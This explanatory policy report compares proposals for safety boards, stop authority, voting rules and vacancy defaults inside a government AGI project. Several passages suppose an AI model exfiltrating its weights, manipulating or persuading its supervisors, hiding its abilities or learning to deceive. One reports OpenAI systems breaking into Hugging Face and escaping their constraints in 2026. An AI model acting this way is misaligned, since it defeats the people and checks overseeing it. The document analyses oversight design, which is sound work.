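# Internal Safety Governance Designs for Government AGI Projects

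## What is a government AGI project, and why would it need safety bodies of its own?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. A single AGI system could plan a clinical trial and argue a tax appeal, each as well as a specialist. In a government AGI project, one or more governments direct the effort to build such a system, whether a public agency or companies under contract do the work. The United States has not announced such a project as of December 2026, but in November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for one modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Several authors have since asked how a state could restrain its own project if it went ahead, and they propose safety bodies and binding rules inside it.

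Definitions of AGI differ. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that reaches human level in all cognitive areas. (The paper draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. It covers only how to limit the damage if the US government runs an AGI project, not whether it should.) The commission's definition is stricter, requiring systems that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A model could be dangerous well before it beats the best human at everything, so a safety rule that applied only "at AGI" would take effect very late under the commission's definition.

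### The vocabulary of the proposals

A model starts with a training run, a long computation in which developers feed data through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that store what the network has learned. A run might occupy a large data centre for three months. Internal deployment comes next, when the developer uses the model inside the organisation, for instance to write code for its successor. This often happens well before any customer sees the model.

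Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. An aligned coding system told to make a failing test pass will fix the program rather than change the test. The main worry behind these designs is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct. For example, a model might copy its weights to outside computers and keep running there after its operators shut down the original.

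The proposals counter this with a handful of mechanisms. A safety board is a body inside or attached to the project that judges whether a step is technically safe. It could be, for example, a panel of outside computer scientists that votes on whether to start the next training run. It matters a great deal whether the board has stop authority, meaning the binding power to halt training or deployment, or can only advise a halt. A capability gate is a checkpoint that the project may not pass until the board, or whoever holds that role, has accepted specified evidence of safety. For example, engineers might have to clear a gate before they connect a trained model to the internet.

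The evidence at a gate is usually a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, a team might argue that a model can safely write code on an isolated network because it failed every test of its ability to break out, and attach the results. A red team attacks a system or its safeguards to find failures. It might spend a month trying to get bioweapon instructions out of a model that should refuse. A reserved share is a fixed part of the project's computing power or budget that may go only to alignment and safety research, such as one chip in every five.

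### The 2024 recommendation

According to the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report each year on the national security implications of trade with China. The commission can recommend laws but cannot make them. Its November 2024 report contained 32 recommendations. The first, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, reports that little else in the document stood out, but that this recommendation immediately got the attention of every researcher in the field.

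The commission's recommendation included two concrete measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with matching funding. The Pentagon would give the work a "DX rating", the highest priority mark in US defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. Both measures would speed up the project, but neither includes a process for judging whether the resulting system is safe to switch on. Much of the later work on safety bodies tries to address this gap.

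Other critics object to using the Manhattan Project as a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for a large national AGI programme modelled on Apollo instead. (Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer; Chessen is a former diplomat.) They estimate that both programmes cost about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today. Apollo was public and civilian, while the Manhattan Project was a classified military effort with a single intended use. They argue that a secret, centralised AGI project would concentrate power in a few hands, increase public suspicion of the technology and push China towards a militarised race. More recently, Gibbons (2026) argues more broadly in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

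The Apollo model would make outside scrutiny easier, but it is unclear by how much. Chessen and Martell also expect the most expensive models to become national assets that need protection from theft and tampering. Even a public, civilian programme would therefore restrict outside access to its most powerful models, which are the ones that most need checking.

### Forms a project could take

In the most centralised form, one agency employs the researchers, controls the computers and trains the models. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses this case and sees one advantage for safety. AI companies compete, and at least one reserves the right in its safety policy to relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer pulls ahead. A single project could set the same thresholds for halting work on every American frontier model, though these would not bind rivals abroad. Citing RAND Corporation research, she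 adds that a government might want control because private companies, without government help, may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights.

The commission's version leaves the work with companies and directs it through contracts. Those contracts need not be voluntary. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts the national defence requires. The Act also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. A president could direct most advanced chips to one project and so all but prohibit frontier training elsewhere, without formally nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, though lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

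A safety board would work very differently in an agency than under a contract. In an agency, an order to stop goes to the agency's own staff. Under a contract, it goes to a company whose engineers also answer to managers and shareholders, so the government would have to write the board's powers into the contract before work began. The government would also need to make sure contractor staff could use the project's complaint channel, since some federal agencies open theirs only to direct employees.

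A coalition of states could also pool money to build AGI in a shared laboratory, somewhat as European governments jointly run the CERN physics laboratory. Each member might hold a veto over dangerous steps. But a coalition also adds a way for a veto to fail, because the other members could continue without the one that objected. Most of the detailed thinking about safety bodies concerns a single American project and would need reworking for a coalition.

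Real programmes mix these forms. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and operated the project's plutonium plant at Hanford, and British scientists worked at the Los Alamos laboratory.

### Why outside checks would reach such a project poorly

A private AI company gets a lot of informal scrutiny. Customers and academics test its products, reporters call its staff, and employees who lose faith in its safety work can resign and explain why. Classifying a project would prevent most of this scrutiny, and employees who described the work to a newspaper would risk prosecution.

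Legal protection for insiders who raise concerns is also uncertain. A US statute protects government contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that an AI researcher could easily meet that standard, since experts disagree widely about how likely the dangers are and when they would arrive. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Some agencies run internal dissent channels, but the federal office that handles whistleblower cases calls it "untested" whether the statutory protections cover people who use them.

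A government project also raises the question of who would regulate whom. American rules on frontier AI have mostly given the government information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and to share what their red teams found. It did not require particular tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives officials an early look at powerful new models, for up to 30 days according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

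Arrangements like these assume that the developer and the overseer are different people with different interests. If the state is the developer, the official who receives the warning works for the same executive branch that wants the system finished. In nuclear power, by contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse an outside company's reactor design and loses nothing if the reactor goes unbuilt.

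A check that applies when a product reaches the public also can't prevent harm that occurs earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a spy could steal the weights of a model that only the project's own staff use, or those staff could misuse it. Even during training, she argues, a sufficiently powerful model might copy itself out of the data centre, manipulate its supervisors, or speed up AI research until humans could no longer follow what was happening. Developers may get little warning, because models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted.

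Parts of that list remain conjecture, but AI systems have already acted outside their developer's limits. In July 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes this as the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints.

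Secret programmes in the United States already have outside overseers, such as inspectors general and congressional committees with security clearances. Whether adding AI experts to those bodies would be enough depends largely on how fast a dangerous situation would develop. If it took months, a well-staffed committee might notice in time, though it would still depend on people inside the project who run the tests and are free to report bad results. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a "hard takeoff", in which a system improves itself to far beyond human level within hours or even minutes. She calls this possibility speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. If it happened, only someone in the building with authority to halt the run would be of any use. But an internal body's members work alongside the people they have to restrain, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisational incentives to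 favour whoever offers the less cautious assessment.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no publicly known project that fits the description, though nobody outside government can rule out a secret one. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In the AI literature, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, but in the force's name it means only artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the new term the old one's existing legal definition.

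The force is a coordinating body. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Their job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and to handle the government's dealings with companies, consumers and religious groups, among others. According to the charter, which the Wall Street Journal saw and Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes, the force will review AI risks and how the government learns of breaches and hacks, then recommend improvements under existing legal authorities. It has 120 days to report, which runs to about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the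 announcement. Its remit does not include training a model or approving someone else's training run.

Later news has not changed this. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Later that month Clayton also became temporary head of the White House cybersecurity office, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), which cites Axios. On 28 November Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* still described a task force chaired by Clayton.

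The federal programme that looks most like a state AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) puts the Energy Department in charge of joining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform. Its stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the columnist Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take over these companies because oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction, but the administration has so far preferred a voluntary accord under which the companies police themselves.

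The safety bodies in the proposals exist only on paper. A board that looks powerful on an organisation chart may have only an advisory vote, depend for its evidence on the team that wants to proceed, or answer to an official who can quickly override its refusal. The test for each safety mechanism is therefore who can stop the work, on what evidence, and who can overrule them.

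## Who has proposed designs, and how do they differ?

The most detailed plan for restraining an American AGI project from within is Hastings-Woodhouse's, published in September 2025. Other writers have outlined whole projects in which final decisions rest with a vote of governments, an agency that supervises companies, or a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. The designs differ most on what happens after someone refuses permission, and several do not cover that case.

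### American projects

Hastings-Woodhouse based her design on interviews in which she brought a set of questions but let each expert steer the conversation. This approach suits a subject with no working example to study. It also means that her recommendations, which nobody has yet tried on an AGI project, rest on informed judgement and on analogies with fields such as nuclear regulation.

She announces four priorities for the project's leaders but sets out only three. The first is to keep measuring how hard alignment is, for example by checking whether methods that reduce deception still work as models grow. The second is to stay willing to abandon a fast race to AGI if the evidence turns bad. The third is to plan from the start for what follows success, including the possibility that a rival threatens to attack as the project nears its goal.

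Seven safety features put these priorities into practice, and four of them govern warnings and permissions inside the project. Technical staff must report dangerous capabilities through protected channels. Any technical staff member can briefly halt a training run, but a longer pause needs approval from more senior people. A board of civilian technical experts votes on whether the project may pass each checkpoint. Auditors examine how well the project manages its risks, and a separate team estimates their size.

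A geopolitics division would track China's progress towards AGI and prepare for crises such as the theft of model weights or an attempted coup by people inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep this division apart from the teams that build the models, because those teams could use exaggerated reports of a rival's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project incautious. If the board found a danger that would take a long time to fix, the division's plan would be to tell China that the project had paused, offer evidence of the danger and seek a treaty.

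Because such a treaty would need a way to catch cheating, she adds a verification project to develop tools for checking that other countries are not training forbidden models. One candidate is a chip that blocks certain computations, and a report she cites estimates that engineers could build convincing prototypes with about 18 months of concerted work. The verification team would sit outside the secret core, probably in an Energy Department laboratory, so that it could work with foreign researchers.

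The last feature is a plan for AI systems that do AI research. If they made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so she wants a hard limit on how much the project's own models may speed up development.

The arrows between these bodies in Hastings-Woodhouse's organisation chart represent information, not orders, so they are little help in settling who is in charge. In the text, she proposes that Congress give the board its authority by statute. The president could order a halt alone, but the board would have the final say on whether to resume. She gives no procedure for handling a president who wants to restart against the board's wishes.

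The rules would also constrain the project early and often. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more capable than today's, and she concludes that following her protocols would delay AGI until researchers make several scientific breakthroughs. She thinks the project should prepare for that delay. That is a lot to ask of a government that has just set up a project to build AGI first, and her board would probably face its hardest test within the first few checkpoints.

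Harris and Harris (2025) propose a less restrictive American design in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. They redacted parts of the published version, including a passage on what they think would help most if the United States were in a close race with China and doubted its ability to control its own systems.

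Their interviews pointed to the Energy Department as the most likely owner because it has expertise in supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run frontier AI research day to day. The companies would therefore build the system in a public-private partnership. The department would supervise at a high level but closely monitor security, control of the AI, and the integrity of the chain of command.

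Harris and Harris want the project to be able to halt development if there is evidence of a serious security breach, technical evidence that a superintelligence would be too hard to control, or signs that oversight is failing. They do not say who would give the order. They list as open questions how many people should have to approve a major decision and which decisions count as major.

Harris and Harris propose a funding plan that could make a halt harder. Private investors would fund much of the capabilities work and take a share of the profits from models that the project could sell securely. The government would pay directly for security, control and oversight. Investors who had put in hundreds of billions of dollars would lose money during any long pause and would probably lobby against one. Harris and Harris argue that checks must be in place before anyone needs them, but they also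 warn that checks slow the work, and their top priority is a substantial lead over China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives even less detail in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which did much to popularise the idea of a government project. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI companies and cloud providers would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, perhaps through a joint venture with the Pentagon. He wants government in charge mainly because it would provide what he calls a "sane chain of command". He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test.

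Aschenbrenner imagines the project's leaders considering a three-month delay to the next training run after ambiguous alignment results, when an intelligence report reveals that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. He offers no rule for who decides whether to delay or what evidence should settle the question. In a footnote, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. He acknowledges that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks would work. Without a further rule, a chain of command establishes who may order a training run but gives nobody the right to refuse one.

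### Projects shared between states

The most exact voting rules are in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty from Forethought, a group that studies how the world might manage the arrival of very advanced AI. The proposed project, an "Intelsat for AGI", is modeled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and gave each member votes roughly in proportion to its investment. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, to improve the chance that China takes part, but could join later.

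The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone with its 52 per cent of the votes. In the main text of the note, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The founders could then pass any major decision if they all agreed, because the other founders' 15 per cent would bring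 the total to 67 per cent. The United States could also seek the 15 points it needs from other shareholders, without the support of most founders. Under both versions, it could block any decision.

The treaty text also does not settle whether companies' non-voting shares count towards the total. If they did not count, and companies had bought at least 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States alone would hold two-thirds of the votes.

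For safety, the list of major decisions matters more than these fractions. The treaty's list includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, which company develops it and what limits to place on the values the AI learns, but not whether to start a training run. The United States could therefore approve a bigger run alone, even though a powerful model might become dangerous before its training ends. Only a "responsible scaling policy", a document that ties each rise in capability to specified safeguards, might prevent this. The treaty requires the project to adopt one by a two-thirds vote and follow it, but leaves the contents for later. Unless the policy is strict enough to constrain scaling, the United States would keep sole control over that decision.

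Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gains enough of a lead to slow down later. It sets aside none of that computing power for safety research. The leaders of the founding countries would hold kill switches for the data centres, although the draft treaty leaves these out. The treaty would be interim, to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

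The note warns that many of its details are probably wrong and that its author does not plan to continue this line of research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives a similar warning about most of the group's work on the subject. The note is still useful because it is specific enough for readers to find its flaws.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposes a more restrictive international plan, under which a single secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else and require cloud-computing companies to prevent them. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, a thousandth of the 10^27 in Forethought's treaty. It also suggests lowering the limit over time, because better algorithms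 let developers build the same model with less computation.

The consortium would begin with models about as capable as those of 2023 and try to produce safer designs at the same level. It would move on to slightly more capable systems only after proving those designs safe. If the proof failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan also keeps work halted unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue.

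Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify a voting procedure for this rule. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes the same consortium under a global cap on computing power, leaves the judgement to "world leaders and AI experts" without explaining how they would reach it. This omission is serious because member states could disagree for years about whether a proof was good enough, and those that wanted the benefits sooner would have a reason to accept a weaker one.

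The plan also depends on every capable country accepting the ban, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether this is politically feasible. One drawback of centralisation they discuss is that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, so they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. They also see a conflict between openness and secrecy, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research.

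In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly doubts that a jointly owned "CERN for AGI" could prevent espionage, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. Particle physicists do not have this problem because their results are not dangerous to steal. The laboratory also would not stop a country or company from running its own project, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from building a competing satellite system, Intersputnik.

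### The designs side by side

In the table, "left open" means that the main description of a design contains no rule on the point.

| Design | Who decides | By what vote | Who can stop the work | Who can overrule a stop | Reserve for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Board of technical experts under an act of Congress | Supermajority at checkpoints | Technical staff briefly; the president; the board | Board alone decides on restarting; no rule for a president who disagrees | Dedicated safety teams; share left open |
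| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Member states, weighted by shares | Simple majority; two-thirds for major decisions | Founders' leaders, through kill switches (main text only) | Left open | Left open |
| Harris and Harris | Energy Department supervises, companies build; sign-off left open | Left open | Left open, though three conditions justify a halt | Left open | "Significant" compute and talent budget; no figure |
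| Situational Awareness | Government chain of command | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium | Left open | The consortium, if it cannot prove safety | Left open | Safety is the whole mandate; no separate share |

Of the topics in the table, overruling a stop is the one that the fewest designs address. A president who believes that a rival is three months behind would seek that power, and if the project's founding documents didn't cover it, the project would have to settle the matter during a crisis. None of the five designs specifies how much computing power or money safety researchers would receive, so a director could cut their budget to almost nothing without breaking a rule.

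### Would one project make safeguards easier to impose, or easier to remove?

All five designs assume that centralising AGI development is acceptable, or at least that it may happen anyway. The best argument for centralising is that it could give developers more time to work on safety. Bostrom, who does not take a side on the number of developers, explains that a leading developer may need to pause at some critical level of capability while its alignment team tests more safeguards. If competitors are close behind, pausing may let the least careful of them win the race. A single project with no domestic competitor could pause without that fear. Centralising would also mean fewer separate attempts, each with its own chance of producing a system that nobody can control.

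Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes the opposite, that centralising is "probably net bad", but stresses how uncertain this is. The main risk it identifies is the concentration of power. A single project could have transparency rules and limits on its legal authority, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

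Suppose one of three AI companies hides a bad test result. Experts at the other two could recognise the problem, and their employers would gain from exposing it. If the state merges all three, those experts become colleagues under the same secrecy rules, and whoever runs the project can weaken a transparency rule without fearing a competitor's reaction. Forethought reports finding no plan that comes close to being robust enough to make such a project respect its checks once it had enormous power.

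This argument's weak point is that companies' safeguards are also a matter of policy, and companies can drop them because of competition, as Anthropic's safety policy expressly allows. Forethought replies that regulation could restrain the race between companies, and that companies might compete to look more responsible. But the second effect only works if customers care about safety and can tell which systems are safer. They may not be able to tell, since even experts struggle to test whether a model is hiding its abilities.

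The effect on the race with China is even less clear. A merged project could pool American chips and build a bigger lead, which would leave more time for caution. But China might respond by centralising its own effort and trying harder to steal the weights. If leaders had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would also find it politically harder to slow down at the critical moment, even with a comfortable lead.

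Bostrom proposes to leave AGI with one or more companies and open them to investors worldwide. Shares could come in several classes, for instance with one, ten or a thousand votes per share, and governments could reserve the most powerful class for countries that accept common safety rules. The host government would still regulate the company, and could forbid a product, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met a standard. In exchange, it would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom calls this a kind of "dual veto", because the company and the state would each have enough power to resist the other. He also thinks it is fairer than a purely American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere.

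A regulated private project would keep the developer and the overseer apart, unlike a state project, but the separation might not last. If there were a single company, the government could subsidise it, hold back its competitors and exempt it from antitrust law, and the officials responsible would then want it to succeed. Bostrom also admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company or adding an oversight board, which would make the regulator more of an insider again.

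Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares in the company so that they will defend it against seizure, but these shareholders would also lose money if the state ordered a two-year halt.

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which Adam Thierer wrote for the R Street Institute think tank in June 2026, raises a broader objection. Senator Bernie Sanders had just called for public ownership of half of each large AI company, and news outlets had reported that Trump administration officials were discussing stakes in some of them. Thierer rejects both outright state ownership and softer forms such as equity stakes. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that innovation would stagnate. He would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

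If he is right about the slowdown, R Street Institute would see the lost speed as damage, while Hastings-Woodhouse is prepared to delay AGI until the safety research catches up. His argument is little help in judging whether a safety board inside a state project would survive, though it does show a real downside if the project turned out to be slow and badly run without being any more careful.

Both sides could be right about safeguards, but at different stages of a project. A government setting up a single project can write strict rules into it at the start, when it still needs money from Congress and credibility from outside experts. Whether those rules last depends on who must agree to change them. Abolishing Hastings-Woodhouse's board would require another act of Congress. The United States would normally need partners to amend Forethought's treaty, though it could keep approving training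 runs without them. No law or treaty yet fixes the safety rules in the plans of Aschenbrenner and of Harris and Harris, so the official who issued a rule could probably withdraw it.

Legal consent only helps while the project needs something from the people who give it. Forethought's note gives unusually concrete examples of this leverage. The Netherlands and other countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold advanced chips or the lithography machines that make them, and to ban their citizens from working on an American project. These threats would be most effective before the data centres were built, because once the project had installed its chips and its own AI systems were doing much of the research, the partners would have far less to withhold.

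## How would a safety board with power to stop the project work?

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, Congress would give the safety board two main powers. The project could not train a large model at a new level of computing power without the board's approval. It would also need approval for each kind of research it wanted a finished model to do, so the board might let a model write code for experiments but not run them. Board members could order technical staff to send them reports, and would have the same access to data centres, documents and people as contractors on site.

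The board would focus mainly on the project's largest model, which is probably the most dangerous. A large project may have dozens of small training runs underway at once to tune settings or find bugs, and a board that voted on each would have little time for anything else.

Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety. It could rule that a model was too dangerous to train further, but other officials would decide what to tell China about the halt. She wants this limit because a board that also chose how to use AGI would hold too much power. She concedes that the boundary is blurred. If intelligence analysts wanted a model to forecast a rival's moves, the board could test how often the model made misleading predictions. But a forecast could also help bring about the event it predicted, which is a question of strategy as well as safety.

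The members would be civilians who could judge a safety case for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse finds a partial precedent in the Interim Committee of 1945, a civilian-led body within the Manhattan Project that advised the president on nuclear energy. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Many of the project's scientists disagreed with the four about using the bomb against Japan and set out their objections in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. On the board she proposes, the experts would be full members with binding votes.

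A simple majority could decide matters that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test or changing what staff must report. More serious decisions, such as restarting a run after a pause or letting a model pass a development checkpoint, would need a supermajority. The checkpoints would come before the main training run, before fine-tuning, and before internal use. The project would need another vote whenever it wanted to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

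### From the first alarm to the board's vote

A model in training could become dangerous between board meetings, so Hastings-Woodhouse adds an emergency pause that even the most junior technical staff can start. Suppose an engineer notices at two in the morning that a half-trained model is trying to reach machines outside its own cluster. Without a manager's agreement, the engineer could tell the one person on duty to halt the training, and that person would do it. Senior staff would take turns in this post and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of acting.

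The engineer might have to send a written justification for the pause to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Staff could resolve the problem at a lower level, though Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty patches because trying to train away bad behaviour can teach a model to deceive. If staff could not resolve it, the board would decide whether to resume the run or extend the pause.

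The president could also order an immediate halt, for example because a foreign government was alarmed by the project's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centre cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch in the White House. The president's order would therefore go through the same duty officer as the engineer's. Because both orders depend on that officer, the project would need a rule for what happens if the officer does not answer the phone.

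The plan also doesn't settle what happens between the first hour and the board's vote. If every extension needs approval, the run would presumably restart when approval fails to arrive. But Hastings-Woodhouse also says that training should resume only after the technical team has presented a safety case and a supermajority of the board has agreed. Suppose three hours have passed, the risk team believes the threat is real, and only two board members have responded. The model would go back into training under the rule on extensions but stay off under the rule on restarting. Keeping it off fits her general approach better, but the statute would have to specify this.

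An employee could abuse this power. A foreign agent on the staff, for instance, could raise false alarms to slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. But experts disagree about how fast a dangerous situation would develop, so even a quick review might be too slow. She therefore thinks the most cautious policy is to let any employee pause the project immediately, and accepts some risk of sabotage. Her main safeguard is to require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

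Arithmetic supports her on isolated false alarms. A three-month training run lasts about 2,160 hours, so a one-hour halt delays it by less than 0.05 per cent, plus restart time. Someone who raised a false alarm every day would slow the run by about 4 per cent and would soon attract attention. The one-hour limit gives much less protection against a saboteur who can fake evidence good enough to persuade senior staff to extend the pause.

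Other industries already give junior staff similar powers. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops it. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew to speak up. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that workers may refuse a task without penalty if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a right covers only the worker's own labour, so an engineer who could halt a national project would have far more power. The engineer would often have weaker evidence too. A Toyota worker can usually point to the faulty part, but someone watching a training run may have only a strange log entry.

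### Vacant seats and the default

Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how many seats the board would have, how large a supermajority it would need, or what would happen if a seat fell vacant, though the vacancy rule could easily matter most.

Suppose the board has five seats and approves a training run by a two-thirds vote. Two-thirds of five is 3.33, so a full board needs four votes. Then two members leave and nobody replaces them. If the law counts all five seats, approval still takes four votes, but only three members remain. The project stops, even if all three believe the run is safe. If the law counts only the members in office, two-thirds of three is two, so two people can approve a run that would have needed four votes from the full board.

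| Members in office | Votes to approve, counting all five seats | Votes to approve, counting members in office |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 (impossible) | 2 |
| 2 | 4 (impossible) | 2 |
| 1 | 4 (impossible) | 1 |

Changing the required majority does little to solve this. If the law required a simple majority of all five seats, the three remaining members could approve a run if they all agreed, but one more resignation would make approval impossible again. Many boards also have a quorum, a minimum number of members who must take part in a decision. With a quorum of three, a board of two cannot vote, whatever majority the law requires.

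The outcome then depends on the default, which is what happens when the board reaches no decision. So far the example has assumed that the project must wait for the board's permission. Suppose instead that the project may go ahead unless four of the five seats vote to forbid it. With the same two seats empty, only three members can vote, so the board cannot forbid anything.

The default also affects who gains from an empty seat. If the project must wait for permission, a president who wants the next training run has a strong reason to nominate members quickly, but would naturally look for people likely to say yes. Senators who opposed the project could also stop it by refusing to confirm anyone, without ever arguing about safety. If the project may proceed unless the board objects, a president in a hurry can leave the seats empty. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints require permission, which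 is the safer default, but she would need to protect it with an explicit rule that counts every seat, including vacant ones.

Vacancies can leave a board unable to make decisions for months. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between American employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. According to the National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026), it lacked a quorum for nearly a year after one member was fired in January 2025. Its regional offices still investigated some complaints and held some elections, but the board could not issue final decisions. If an AGI board with the power to approve training runs lost its quorum for that long, the project would have to either wait or proceed without the check that Congress had set up.

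### The nuclear board that inspired the design

Hastings-Woodhouse models her board's membership mainly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at the sites where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government shielded this work from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm. Congress created the DNFSB in 1988 after revelations of reckless operations.

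By statute, its members must be civilians and "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety". The president appoints all five with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

The DNFSB can investigate a hazard, require reports from the Energy Department and recommend changes, but it cannot compel the department to make them. The Secretary of Energy must respond to a recommendation and may reject it. The statute, available on govinfo, also provides that neither an action by the board nor "a failure to act" may delay or prevent the construction of new buildings. Work therefore goes ahead by default. The DNFSB's copy of the 2016 statute describes the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the sites. A safety board inside an AGI project would have to counter the same conflict of interest.

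A dispute over the Savannah River Site, which handles tritium (a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons), shows how little the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can do when the Department of Energy rejects its advice. In Recommendation 2019-2, the DNFSB asked the department to better protect workers there, who could receive large radiation doses in an accident such as a fire after an earthquake. The department rejected the recommendation. In October 2023 the DNFSB asked for yearly reports on safety improvements instead, and the department missed the April 2026 deadline for one of them.

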